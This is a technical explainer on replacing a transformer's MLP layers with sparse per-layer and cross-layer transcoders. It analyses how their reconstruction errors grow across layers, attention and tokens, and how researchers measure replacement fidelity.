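# Error accumulation when every MLP layer of a transformer is replaced by sparse transcoders

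## Replacing a transformer's MLP layers with sparse transcoders

A transcoder is a sparse neural network trained to imitate a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a component of nearly every transformer layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use transcoders to study how a model arrives at its outputs, because a sparse network is easier to interpret than the MLP it imitates. The imitation is never exact. Replacing one MLP with its transcoder makes the model's predictions only slightly worse, but replacing all of them without correcting the errors can make the predictions much worse. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a test set that excluded easy tokens.

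### What an MLP layer does, and why it is hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the token that comes next. Inside a transformer, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. The stream begins as an embedding, a vector that encodes the token itself, and each layer then reads from it and adds to it. Attention goes first and moves information between positions: each attention head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions (its attention pattern) and adds a weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP layer comes next and handles each position on its own. With x_pre^l for the stream entering layer l,

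```
x_mid^l     = x_pre^l + (summed output of the attention heads in layer l)
x_pre^(l+1) = x_mid^l + MLP^l(x_mid^l)
```

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This makes attention fairly easy to follow. For a given attention pattern, a head's output is a linear function of the stream, so one can trace a signal through the head by multiplying matrices. This method doesn't work for an MLP because it has a nonlinearity in the middle.

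Looking at the MLP's individual neurons doesn't help much either, because a single neuron tends to fire for many unrelated concepts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software library of that name, attributes this to pressure on models to represent many more concepts than they have neurons.

Before transcoders, the usual approach was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that reconstructs a vector from inside the model out of a few readable features. An SAE describes what the model represents at one point, but it doesn't show how an MLP turns the features before it into the features after it, because each feature is a mixture of many neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on one input in which a feature for Polish surnames makes a later feature fire. An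 experiment on one input can't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature stays off on some other inputs where the Polish-surname feature fires. Averaging over many inputs loses what happened on each one.

### The per-layer transcoder and the cross-layer transcoder

They addressed this by training a wider, sparsely active network to reproduce the MLP's output from its input. Others had suggested the idea, once under the name "MLP stretchers", but had not explored it in detail. Each hidden unit of the network is a feature with an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature fires on a given input, and the feature adds its decoder vector to the output in proportion to that strength.

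Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders makes the connection between two features in different layers easy to calculate. At the same token position, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation varies with the input, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so part of the Polish-surname question can be answered without any input.

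In the notation of Ameisen and colleagues, let x^l be the residual stream that the MLP of layer l reads and y^l what that MLP outputs. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) computes

```
a^l = JumpReLU(W_enc^l x^l)
ŷ^l = W_dec^l a^l
```

where a^l holds the feature activations, W_enc^l and W_dec^l are matrices of encoder and decoder vectors, and ŷ^l is the attempted copy of y^l. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. (Dunefsky and colleagues used plain ReLU, which cuts off at zero, and added constant bias vectors.) The difference y^l − ŷ^l is the error term.

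In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a design that Hanna and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Lindsey and others, the features read in exactly the same way but write more widely. A feature at layer l has a separate decoder vector for layer l and for every later layer, so the copy of any one MLP output is a sum over all the features at or before it:

```
ŷ^l = Σ (l' = 1 … l)  W_dec^(l'→l) a^l'
```

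Anthropic's 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so transcoders replace 17 MLPs. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature has 17 decoder vectors if it is in the earliest of those layers and one if it is in the last. This design is meant to reduce the number of features. A model often keeps amplifying the same concept layer after layer, and a CLT can represent all of that with one feature, while per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need a copy in each layer.

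### Training on the original model's activations

Training minimizes a sum of two losses. For Anthropic's CLTs they are

```
L_MSE      = Σ_l ‖ŷ^l − y^l‖²
L_sparsity = λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^l‖ · a_i^l)
```

L_MSE penalizes differences between the transcoder's output and the MLP's. L_sparsity penalizes active features. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty behaves roughly like a count of active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents the transcoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors, which would leave its output unchanged. The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the transcoder gives up for sparsity. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same approach for single layers, with the sum of the activations as a simpler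 sparsity penalty.

Every x^l and y^l in these formulas comes from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ran that model over a large body of text, stored the activations of all its layers, and trained on them, using about 3 billion tokens for the largest 18-layer run. So the features of layer 10 always train on the input that the real layer 10 received, however poorly the features of layers 1 to 9 reproduce their own MLPs. An error at layer 3 adds exactly its squared size to the loss. The loss doesn't include the error's effect on layer 4, and the features of layer 4 never train on an input that contains such errors.

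Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with zero reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's, and might go badly wrong on inputs unlike those it trained on. Transcoders can instead be trained end-to-end, through the whole model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compares PLTs and CLTs trained this way with ones trained layer by layer. Below, "transcoder" means one trained layer by layer unless the text says otherwise.

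### How researchers score a replacement

Five measures cover most of the published results. The numbers in the last column are made up for illustration.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-token agreement | Share of test tokens on which the replacement and the original rank the same next token first | Same first choice on 120 of 200 tokens: 60% |
| KL divergence | Σ p ln(p/q) over possible next tokens, with p from the original and q from the replacement; zero means identical | Original gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2, replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4: 0.09 |
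| Added cross-entropy loss | Rise in the average of −ln(probability given to the token that really came next) | Probability of the real next token falls from 0.5 to 0.4: 0.22 |
| Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) | Squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the true MLP output | Squared error 5, variance 50: 0.10 |
| L0 | Average number of active features per token, either per layer or over all layers | 80, 90 and 94 active features on three tokens: 88 |

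Agreement, KL divergence and added loss all evaluate the output of a model with replaced components, but a replacement can do well on one and badly on another. In the KL example, both models rank the same token first, so agreement would be perfect. If the original had split its probability 0.51 to 0.49 between two tokens, a much smaller shift could have changed the top token. Added loss depends on how well each model predicts the actual text, so a replacement can differ from the original on many tokens and have little added loss if it predicts the text about as well on average.

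Measurement conventions also vary. For instance, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) computes KL divergence over the 100 highest-scoring tokens at one position per prompt, so its values are hard to compare with averages over running text.

FVU and L0 describe the transcoders themselves and can be computed from stored activations, without running a replaced model. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, has an L0 of 88 over all layers, so fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a typical token. Its normalized reconstruction error, a measure similar to FVU, averages about 11.5% across layers.

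### One layer replaced

The simplest way to use a transcoder is to replace one MLP layer and leave the rest of the model intact. Dunefsky and colleagues did this in three models: GPT2-small (in the ninth of its twelve layers), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B (in layer 15 of each). For each model they trained several transcoders at different sparsity settings, swapped each one in for the MLP, and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. They ran the same test on SAEs trained on the MLP's output. They compared both with the original model and with a model whose MLP always outputs its average value.

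At equal sparsity, the transcoders added no more loss than the SAEs in any of the three models. The transcoders' advantage seemed to grow in the larger models, though the researchers lacked the compute to tune the SAEs as thoroughly as they wanted. The transcoder features were about as interpretable as the SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

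The small added loss deserves some caution, however, because even replacing the layer's output with a constant raises the loss by only about 0.1. The losses that Dunefsky and colleagues plot, from the untouched model to the one with a constant MLP output, range from roughly 3.6 to 3.7 in GPT2-small and from about 3.1 to 3.2 in Pythia-1.4B. No transcoder therefore had much room to do harm. A good score here means that the transcoder does much better than a constant at one layer while every other layer works as before, so it doesn't measure how a dozen transcoders behave together.

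A narrower test in the same paper replaced GPT2-small's eleventh MLP layer with a transcoder. This layer matters a great deal when the model completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. With the transcoder, the model still did the task, but less well than the original. Part of the loss came from one feature that raised the scores of all two-digit years equally, and removing it improved the result.

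### Every layer replaced, with no correction

A full replacement model has transcoders in place of all its MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues run it like the original model, except at the MLPs. At each one, they compute that layer's feature activations from the residual stream, then replace the MLP's output with the summed output of the features that write to that layer. Attention runs as usual, with its patterns computed from the current residual stream.

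The first transcoder receives exactly the input that the first MLP would have received. Its output omits an error term, so the next layer's attention heads and transcoder read an altered residual stream. That transcoder then adds its own error, on an input unlike those it was trained on. Ameisen and colleagues call such inputs "off-distribution".

*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same method to an image generator, replacing all 32 MLPs with transcoders and using no error correction. It tests the full replacement because even very small per-block error doesn't establish that the transcoders can serve as drop-in replacements. Bushnaq and colleagues make the comparison systematic by scoring replacements under three protocols. The single-layer protocol replaces one layer, the clean-input protocol gives each transcoder activations from the intact model, and the error-propagating protocol lets errors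 pass to later layers, as they do in a full replacement. A perfectly faithful replacement would score about the same on all three, so a drop from clean-input to error-propagating is a sign that errors are accumulating.

### Every layer replaced, with the errors added back

Most published work that traces a model's reasoning on a particular prompt instead uses an error-corrected replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model. They run the original model on one prompt and record the error term at every layer and token position. Then they run the transcoder version on the same prompt and add each recorded error term back as a constant. During this second run, they hold the attention patterns and the normalization factors (numbers by which a transformer rescales the stream before each layer) at their values from the original run.

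This model's output matches the original's exactly. The embeddings are the same, so the first transcoder receives the same input as the first MLP. It outputs ŷ^1, and adding the constant y^1 − ŷ^1 gives y^1, the original MLP's output. The next layer therefore receives the same residual stream as in the original model, and the same reasoning applies at each later layer. Researchers freeze attention to make the effect of one feature on another linear, so that they can calculate it exactly. The outputs would match without freezing, since the attention heads would receive identical inputs and compute identical patterns.

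A corrected model, which adds each transcoder's error back, matches the original however poor the transcoders are. If a transcoder's features never fire, its output is zero and the error term is the MLP's entire output, so the corrected model still reproduces the original token for token, with 100% agreement and a KL divergence of zero. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a forum post about SAEs, makes the general point that adding the error back turns each substitute into an identity function. Errors no longer compound, and information that the features missed passes through without being interpreted. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise warns that exact agreement on a prompt includes the computation in the error terms.

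An error-corrected model's output on the prompt it was built for can't show how errors accumulate, because each layer's error is cancelled before it reaches the next layer. The correction constants are specific to that prompt, so they no longer match the errors if a word changes or a feature inside the model is altered. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and may drift from it further away.

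Writers use the term "replacement model" inconsistently. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* distinguishes "full" from "local" replacement models, as Ameisen and colleagues do, but many writers say only "replacement model". In the circuit-tracer library, a ReplacementModel is a software object that bundles the original model with its transcoders. A fidelity figure for a "replacement model" means little unless the reader knows whether the transcoders' errors were added back in.

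The replacement score measures how much of an error-corrected model's output depends on the constant error terms. Researchers draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens, and whose edges are the linear effects of one node on another. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Error terms have no incoming edges, so every path traced back from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error term. The replacement score is the share of total path strength that ends at prompt tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it equivalently as the fraction of paths from prompt to output that run entirely through features.

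Suppose an output token draws 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error term, and that feature draws 0.8 of its input from a prompt token and 0.2 from another error term. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The other 44% of the influence on the output starts from error terms, whose values are copied from the original model. These terms make the output match the original model's by construction, so a replacement score of 0.56 does not predict 56% top-token agreement. A companion measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit. It checks each node's immediate inputs for error terms, ignoring any further back, and weights the result by the node's influence.

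## How a small error grows from layer to layer

In a full replacement model, nothing cancels the transcoders' errors, so every later layer reads an altered residual stream. Training keeps each error small, but the damage to the model's output also depends on whether errors from different layers point in similar directions and how later layers respond to them.

### The gap between the two residual streams

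Suppose the original model and a model with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) process the same text. Let d_l be the gap between them at the start of layer l: the replaced model's residual stream minus the original's, at one token position. The gap is zero until the first transcoder writes to the stream. From then on, each layer updates it:

```
d_(l+1) = d_l + ΔA_l + ΔT_l + e_l
```

The old gap d_l carries over because layers only add to the stream. ΔA_l is the change the gap causes in the output of the attention heads, which read earlier token positions as well as this one. ΔT_l is the change the gap causes in the transcoder's output. The last term, e_l, is the error the transcoder makes even on the original model's input. It equals ŷ^l − y^l, the error term with its sign reversed.

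ΔT_l and e_l come from splitting one difference in two. If T^l is the transcoder, x^l the original input and x̃^l the altered one, then

```
T^l(x̃^l) − MLP^l(x^l) = [T^l(x̃^l) − T^l(x^l)] + [T^l(x^l) − MLP^l(x^l)]
                      =         ΔT_l          +           e_l
```

Applying the update rule from the first layer to the last gives

```
d_(L+1) = Σ_l e_l + Σ_l (ΔA_l + ΔT_l)
```

The first sum is fresh error, which the transcoders would produce even if no layer responded to the gap. The second sum contains all the responses, and every one of them traces back to fresh error from an earlier layer. A linear approximation makes this easier to see. If layer l responds to the gap by roughly G_l d_l, where G_l is a matrix, then after three layers

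```
d_4 ≈ e_3 + (I + G_3) e_2 + (I + G_3)(I + G_2) e_1
```

The error from layer 3 arrives unchanged, while the error from layer 1 first passes through layers 2 and 3, each of which may have changed its size or direction. Real layers are not linear, so this description is only approximate, and it becomes less accurate as the gap grows.

The clean-input protocol of Bushnaq and colleagues sets ΔT_l to zero at every layer and keeps the fresh errors, while their error-propagating protocol restores ΔT_l. A drop in score from the first protocol to the second therefore comes from how the transcoders respond to the gap.

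### Adding up seventeen errors

A made-up example shows how addition alone can affect the error. In it, 17 layers are replaced, as in Anthropic's 18-layer model, and the 17 MLP outputs all have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, so their sum has a squared length of 17. Each transcoder makes a squared error of 0.115, the average that Ameisen and colleagues report for their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on that model.

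If the errors point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up to 17 × 0.115 = 1.96. This is 11.5% of the signal's squared length of 17, so the sum has the same relative error as each of its parts. If the errors all point in the same direction, their lengths add instead. Each error has a length of about 0.34, so the total error has a length of about 5.8 and a squared length of about 33, nearly twice that of the signal.

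| How the 17 errors relate | Squared error of the sum, relative to the sum's squared length |
|---|---|
| Unrelated directions | 11.5% |
| Cosine similarity of 0.1 between every two errors | 30% |
| Same direction | 196% |
| Unrelated directions, each error growing 10% longer at every later layer | 79% |
| Unrelated directions, each error growing 10% shorter at every later layer | 3.5% |

Addition alone therefore doesn't make errors compound. The relative error grows only if the errors partly align or later layers amplify them. Neither effect needs to be large. A cosine similarity of only 0.1 between the errors of any two layers more than doubles the total. Amplification of 10% per layer makes the earliest error about 4.6 times as long by the end of the network.

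Replacing every MLP layer can produce a much larger error than replacing one, even if the errors don't compound. In the example, one transcoder gives an error of 0.115 out of 17, or 0.7% of the sum. With 17 transcoders and unrelated errors, the error is 11.5%, which is 17 times as much. So a good score for one replaced layer and a poor score for all of them don't by themselves show that errors compound.

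Unlike in the example, real MLP outputs differ in size and aren't orthogonal, and the residual stream also contains the embedding and the attention outputs, which the transcoders don't replace. The 11.5% figure comes from a CLT, while the recursion above describes PLTs.

### Do errors from different layers line up?

The errors from different layers could plausibly align, because models often amplify one concept over many layers. Suppose the PLTs' dictionaries are all too small to include a feature for some rare concept. Each PLT then omits its own layer's contribution to that concept, and the missing contributions all point in roughly the direction that the model was amplifying. Those errors would add like the aligned errors in the table.

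Evidence from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supports this. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct is not random. A linear function of the original activation predicts about half of this error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones.

Successive layers of a transformer read similar residual streams, since each layer only adds to the stream. Errors that depend predictably on the stream could therefore resemble each other from one layer to the next. This is an inference, because the SAE result concerns the error of a single SAE, while the example above depends on the angle between the errors of transcoders at different layers.

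### Transcoders reading altered inputs

Errors can also compound when one layer's error causes the next transcoder to make new ones. A feature fires when the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream exceeds a threshold, and an error in the stream shifts that dot product. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and the original stream gives it 0.95, so it stays off. If the error adds 0.1, the feature switches on with an activation of 1.05 and adds 1.05 times its decoder vector to the stream. The activation has changed by about ten times the shift that caused it. A small shift can also switch off a feature that should have fired.

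This jump is specific to JumpReLU. With plain ReLU, the output changes only as much as the dot product does. Some other transcoders always keep a fixed number of the strongest features, so a feature that fires wrongly also displaces one that should have fired.

In a large dictionary, even a low rate of mistaken firing can activate many wrong features. The largest CLT on the 18-layer model has 10 million features, so a gap that pushed one inactive feature in 100,000 over its threshold would make about 100 wrong features fire, more than the 88 that normally fire. No source measures the actual rate.

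A response to the gap isn't always a fault. The original MLP would also have responded to an altered input, and a perfect copy should respond in the same way. ΔT_l therefore splits again:

```
ΔT_l = [MLP^l(x̃^l) − MLP^l(x^l)] + [error on x̃^l − error on x^l]
```

The first bracket is the MLP's own response, and the second is the extra error that the transcoder makes because its input has changed. The training loss measures only the error on x^l.

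Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested something close to this second bracket by comparing the Jacobians of MLPs and transcoders. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a component's output changes when its input changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, they found that the transcoders match the MLP's Jacobian mainly through "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both line up with a single neuron of the original MLP. The remaining features help reproduce the MLP's output but don't change with the input the way the MLP does. In the late layers, keeping the MLP's most active neurons and zeroing the rest matched the Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did.

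This matters for accumulation because a transcoder may copy the MLP's output accurately on the original stream and still respond wrongly to small changes in that stream. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the feature activity in the early layers and more than half of it from the middle onward. If the Jacobian result also holds in the early layers, the transcoders there respond least like the MLPs they replaced, and their outputs pass through the most later layers.

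Training through the whole model exposes transcoders to altered inputs but doesn't make them robust in general. Bushnaq and colleagues trained and evaluated PLTs and CLTs on several objectives. The transcoders overfitted to their training objective, so they did worse when evaluated under a different protocol.

### How much of an error the model absorbs

Transformers dampen some disturbances. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment that scales an SAE's reconstruction error to various lengths and measures the resulting KL divergence in the model's predictions. The curves of divergence against error length are typically almost flat at first, so short errors have little effect on the output. Beyond this plateau, the curves rise roughly in a straight line.

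The plateau could explain part of the difference between replacing one layer and replacing them all. In the example above, the sum of 17 unrelated errors is about four times as long as one error. If one error stays on the plateau but the sum of 17 lies beyond it, the output changes much more than 17 separate one-layer tests would suggest, even though no error has been amplified. The experiment disturbed GPT-2 at only one point, so it is still unknown how plateaus behave when every layer adds an error.

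*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that the protection lasts. It reports that synthetic activations built from SAE features lack the plateaus found around real activations, even when the features have realistic statistics and geometry. In a full replacement model every MLP output is a sum of features, so by the middle of the model much of the residual stream resembles the synthetic case. Later layers may then absorb less error than they would if the stream were still close to a real one.

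Researchers have also disputed whether reconstruction errors behave like random noise. In early tests on GPT2-small, replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than twice as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction, which suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful. But a uniformly random direction is a weak comparison because it can fall mostly in dimensions that the model hardly uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* used a random baseline that accounts for the covariance of real activations, and errors from ordinary SAEs changed predictions about as much as that baseline did.

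The errors of ordinary SAEs are therefore about as harmful as noise with the same general shape as the model's activations. But errors in different layers may still depend on each other, and the table above shows that independence keeps the total error small.

SAEs trained end-to-end, on the model's final output, behaved differently in the same experiment. Their reconstruction errors are generally large, but the KL divergence stayed low up to a perturbation length of about 50 and then rose sharply. These errors point in directions where even large perturbations change the model's output little, up to that length.

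Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch between the size of an error and its effect. They kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B, which gave a high KL divergence and a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1, worse than a constant output. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. The KL divergence dropped below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained much higher than theirs. Adding further terms to the correction reduced the FVU but not the KL divergence. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because they trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, whereas ordinary transcoders train only on reconstruction and sparsity. Even so, it shows that halving a transcoder's squared error need not halve its effect on the model's output.

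### Normalization and the growing residual stream

Normalization divides the residual stream by a factor that depends on the stream's norm. In many models, this norm grows from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner found exponential growth in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in their 18-layer model.

Together, these two facts make old errors shrink relative to the residual stream. If the stream's norm grows 10% at each layer, an error that nothing amplifies loses half its relative size in about seven layers. Heimersheim and Turner conjectured that models use this growth to make old information matter less, by writing new information at a larger scale instead of deleting the old.

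To keep a piece of information, a model has to amplify it at many layers, which also amplifies any error in the same direction. An error can also change the normalization factor. Transcoders tend to leave things out, and if the missing outputs reduce the norm of the residual stream, the model divides by a smaller number. Everything left in the stream, including errors, is then larger in the next layer's input.

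Which effect is stronger probably differs between errors. An error in a direction that the model doesn't use should fade, while one that resembles a concept in use should persist or grow. The growth rate in the table is an average over a wide range of rates.

### Anthropic's perturbation test

Ameisen and colleagues measured the feedback more directly on their 18-layer model. They compared the error-corrected model with the original, with attention patterns frozen in both. They disturbed the residual stream at one token position in each model and followed the effects through the later layers.

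They used three kinds of disturbance: adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, and changing the activity of a feature in an earlier layer. They consider the last the most realistic, because random directions may fall in mostly inactive dimensions and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder vectors. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to get the net effect in each model, then compared the two effects.

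One layer after the intervention, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For the largest CLT, the cosine similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across starting layers and kinds of disturbance. The first two numbers are consistent with effects of about the same length, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 differ by a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length. The replacement's response is therefore roughly the right size but points in a somewhat wrong direction.

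The discrepancies compound significantly over later layers. The direction of the effect gets worse gradually, by similar amounts for CLTs of all sizes, with a slight disadvantage for the largest. Its magnitude can go wrong catastrophically, and there the larger dictionaries did clearly worse. (PLTs gave broadly similar cosine similarities.)

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization explains the errors in magnitude. The error-corrected model freezes the normalization factors, so it doesn't scale the stream back down when a disturbance makes it longer. A full replacement model recomputes these factors from the altered stream, so magnitudes might grow much less there. The errors in direction are harder to attribute to frozen normalization, because rescaling a whole vector doesn't change its direction.

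The test measures how the two models' responses diverge after a shared disturbance. It leaves out fresh error, since the correction constants cancel each e_l, and it doesn't show how often a full replacement model would choose the wrong token. The disturbance may also differ in size or direction from the gap that real transcoder errors would produce.

Another result from the same study suggests that larger dictionaries are better on balance. In the full replacement, agreement with the original model's top token rose with the number of CLT features, even though larger CLTs responded worse to disturbances. Their smaller fresh errors seem to have outweighed these worse responses, unless the responses were worse mainly because of the frozen normalization.

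Errors also often cascade when the researchers change one feature and recompute all the features it affects, layer by layer, because each step has to encode and decode the stream again. They prefer to compute the changed MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a range of layers and let the original model continue from there. The replacement model is more accurate over short distances. When the researchers ablated features over a range of three layers on 20 prompts, the influence that the graph assigned to a feature had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it.

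The original model may also be able to repair errors in ways the replacement cannot. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that initially inactive components could switch on after a disturbance and reduce its effect. Training does not push a transcoder to learn this response if the training text seldom triggers it.

### Which layers add the most error

The amount of new error varies from layer to layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. In the version with exactly ten active features in each layer, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, rose above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and fell below 4% in the last layer. The average over all layers was 27.6%.

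This is much higher than the 11.5% on Anthropic's 18-layer model, but the models, dictionary sizes and training text all differ. Ameisen and colleagues also report a larger error of 21.7% for their biggest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, with 235 features active per token across all layers.

The middle layers seem to need more features than the others. Zhuo and colleagues trained another version with the same total of 360 active features per token, but with the division among layers learned during training. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features each, while the last layer averaged fewer than one. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of features a layer received had a correlation of 0.85 with its FVU under the fixed budget.

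The FVU of layers 15 to 19 dropped by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and the average over all layers dropped to 27.1%. The last nine layers, which had lost most of their features, got slightly worse. With this total number of features, most of the difficulty in the middle layers evidently remains no matter how they are distributed.

The position of these layers affects how much their errors accumulate. An error from layer 17 of 36 passes through 19 more layers. At the 10% growth per layer in the earlier example, it would end up about six times as long as it started, while an error from layer 35 would end up 1.1 times as long. If later layers damp errors instead, errors from the middle of the model do less harm than errors from the end.

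FVU alone doesn't show which layer does the most harm, even for fresh error. It is a layer's squared error divided by the variance of that layer's output, so a layer with an FVU of 40% and a small output variance may add a smaller error than one with an FVU of 5% and a large output variance. Later layers may well have larger outputs in a model whose residual stream grows with depth.

The flexible version also raises a practical problem for full replacement, because it ranks the features of all 36 layers together and keeps the strongest 360. Whether a feature in layer 1 fires therefore depends on the scores in layer 36, which in a full replacement model depend on layer 1's output. A model that runs one layer at a time would need a different rule for choosing features, such as a fixed threshold for each feature.

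### Error against the number of layers replaced

A simple way to measure this growth is to replace the first MLP, then the first two, and so on, and plot loss or agreement with the original model against the number of transcoders. The squared error in the residual stream would grow steadily with each replaced layer if new errors only added up, and at an increasing rate if earlier errors made later ones larger. Published curves of this kind for ordinary transcoders in a language model are hard to find.

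*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies a closely related case in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made by further training an existing model. The paper's adapters are sparse transcoders that approximate how this further training changed the MLPs, so they reproduce only the difference between the two models. The researchers replaced the reasoning model's first k layers, its last k layers or one layer at a time with adapter layers, and measured the KL divergence of the output.

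The KL divergence was highest when every layer was replaced, and it decreased steadily as the model kept more of its original layers. The paper concludes that internal errors don't accumulate beyond what shows up in the final output. This rules out the possibility that early adapters make large errors and later adapters cancel them, letting the complete set score well despite those errors. The result is weaker evidence about compounding, because the KL divergence can rise with each replaced layer whether the errors merely add or also amplify each other.

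The adapters also have less to reproduce than a transcoder that replaces an entire MLP, because the existing model's MLPs still do most of the computation.

Small errors also had large effects in the same study when training left out a term called the bridging loss. The hidden states still had a low squared error, but the KL divergence under partial replacement rose substantially.

In the image generator that *DifFRACT* studies, errors can compound over 16 layers and four denoising steps, but the fully replaced model still produced qualitatively the same images from the same prompts. This result doesn't carry over directly to text, because a small error that barely affects an image can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a language model outputs.

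## How the error spreads across tokens and generation steps

The gap d_l between the replaced model and the original is defined at a single token position. A transcoder processes each position separately, as the MLP did, so its errors can reach other positions only through attention. In a language model, they spread only to later positions, because each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. When the model generates text, errors can also spread through the output, because a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token.

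### How attention carries an error

An attention head's output at position t is a weighted mix of what it copies from the positions s that it can read. Write P_ts for the weights, which sum to 1, and W_OV for the fixed matrix that turns the stream at s into the copied vector. In the replaced model, the stream at s has changed from x_s to x̃_s = x_s + d_s and the weight from P_ts to P̃_ts. Leaving normalization aside, the head's output at t changes by

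```
Σ_s P_ts W_OV d_s  +  Σ_s (P̃_ts − P_ts) W_OV x̃_s
```

The first sum is copied error, where the head attends to the right positions but copies vectors that contain errors. The second sum is error from misdirected attention. The head computes a query vector from the stream at t and a key vector from the stream at each s, then applies softmax to the dot products of the query with each key to get positive attention weights that sum to 1. An error at t changes the query and an error at s changes a key, and either can change where the head attends.

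Errors in attention weights can do more damage than errors in the copied vectors, because a weight scales the whole vector. Suppose a head at token 10 puts a weight of 0.6 on token 4 and 0.4 on token 7, and the vectors it copies from them are orthogonal and each have length 5. If the vector from token 4 contains an error of length 0.3, the output changes by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If errors also shift the weights to 0.5 and 0.5, the output changes by a further 0.7 or so, about four times as much. The information from token 7 is still accurate, but it gets too much weight.

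An error in the attention scores shifts attention more when the scores are close. If two tokens have equal scores, an error that raises one of them by 1 changes the split between them from 50/50 to 73/27. If the head gave one token 99% of its attention, lowering that token's score by 1 still leaves it with 97%.

Copied errors partly cancel when a head spreads its attention widely. For example, a head that attends evenly to 100 tokens averages their errors, and if those errors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, the average is a tenth as long as each one. But if the errors all point the same way, because the transcoder leaves out the same concept at every token, they don't cancel.

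Within a forward pass, an error can spread to other tokens only through a later attention layer. The last transcoder writes to the residual stream after the last attention layer, so its error at one token can affect only the prediction at that token. An error from the first transcoder can pass through every later attention layer and reach a distant token directly or through tokens in between.

### Live and frozen attention

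A full replacement model computes its attention patterns from the altered stream, so it has both copied error and misdirected attention. Freezing the patterns at their original values makes P̃_ts − P_ts zero, which removes misdirected attention and leaves copied error. In the error-corrected model of *DifFRACT*, for example, each attention block uses attention weights stored from the original run, but the vectors it copies still depend on the current stream.

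Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models for their perturbation test, so misdirected attention did not contribute to the growing discrepancies they measured. A full replacement model has this additional source of error.

Researchers could also run transcoders without error correction while copying the attention patterns from the original model. Transcoder errors then couldn't change the attention patterns, so the scores would probably be better than those of a full replacement model, and the two aren't directly comparable.

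### Why the first token is a special case

The first token of a text can have far larger activations than the rest. When Zhuo and colleagues trained and evaluated their CLTs, they discarded every token whose activation norm at any layer exceeded 20 times the batch average. Almost all of these were the first token in their sequence. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who worked mainly with PLTs, discarded the first two positions when they evaluated transcoders on web text.

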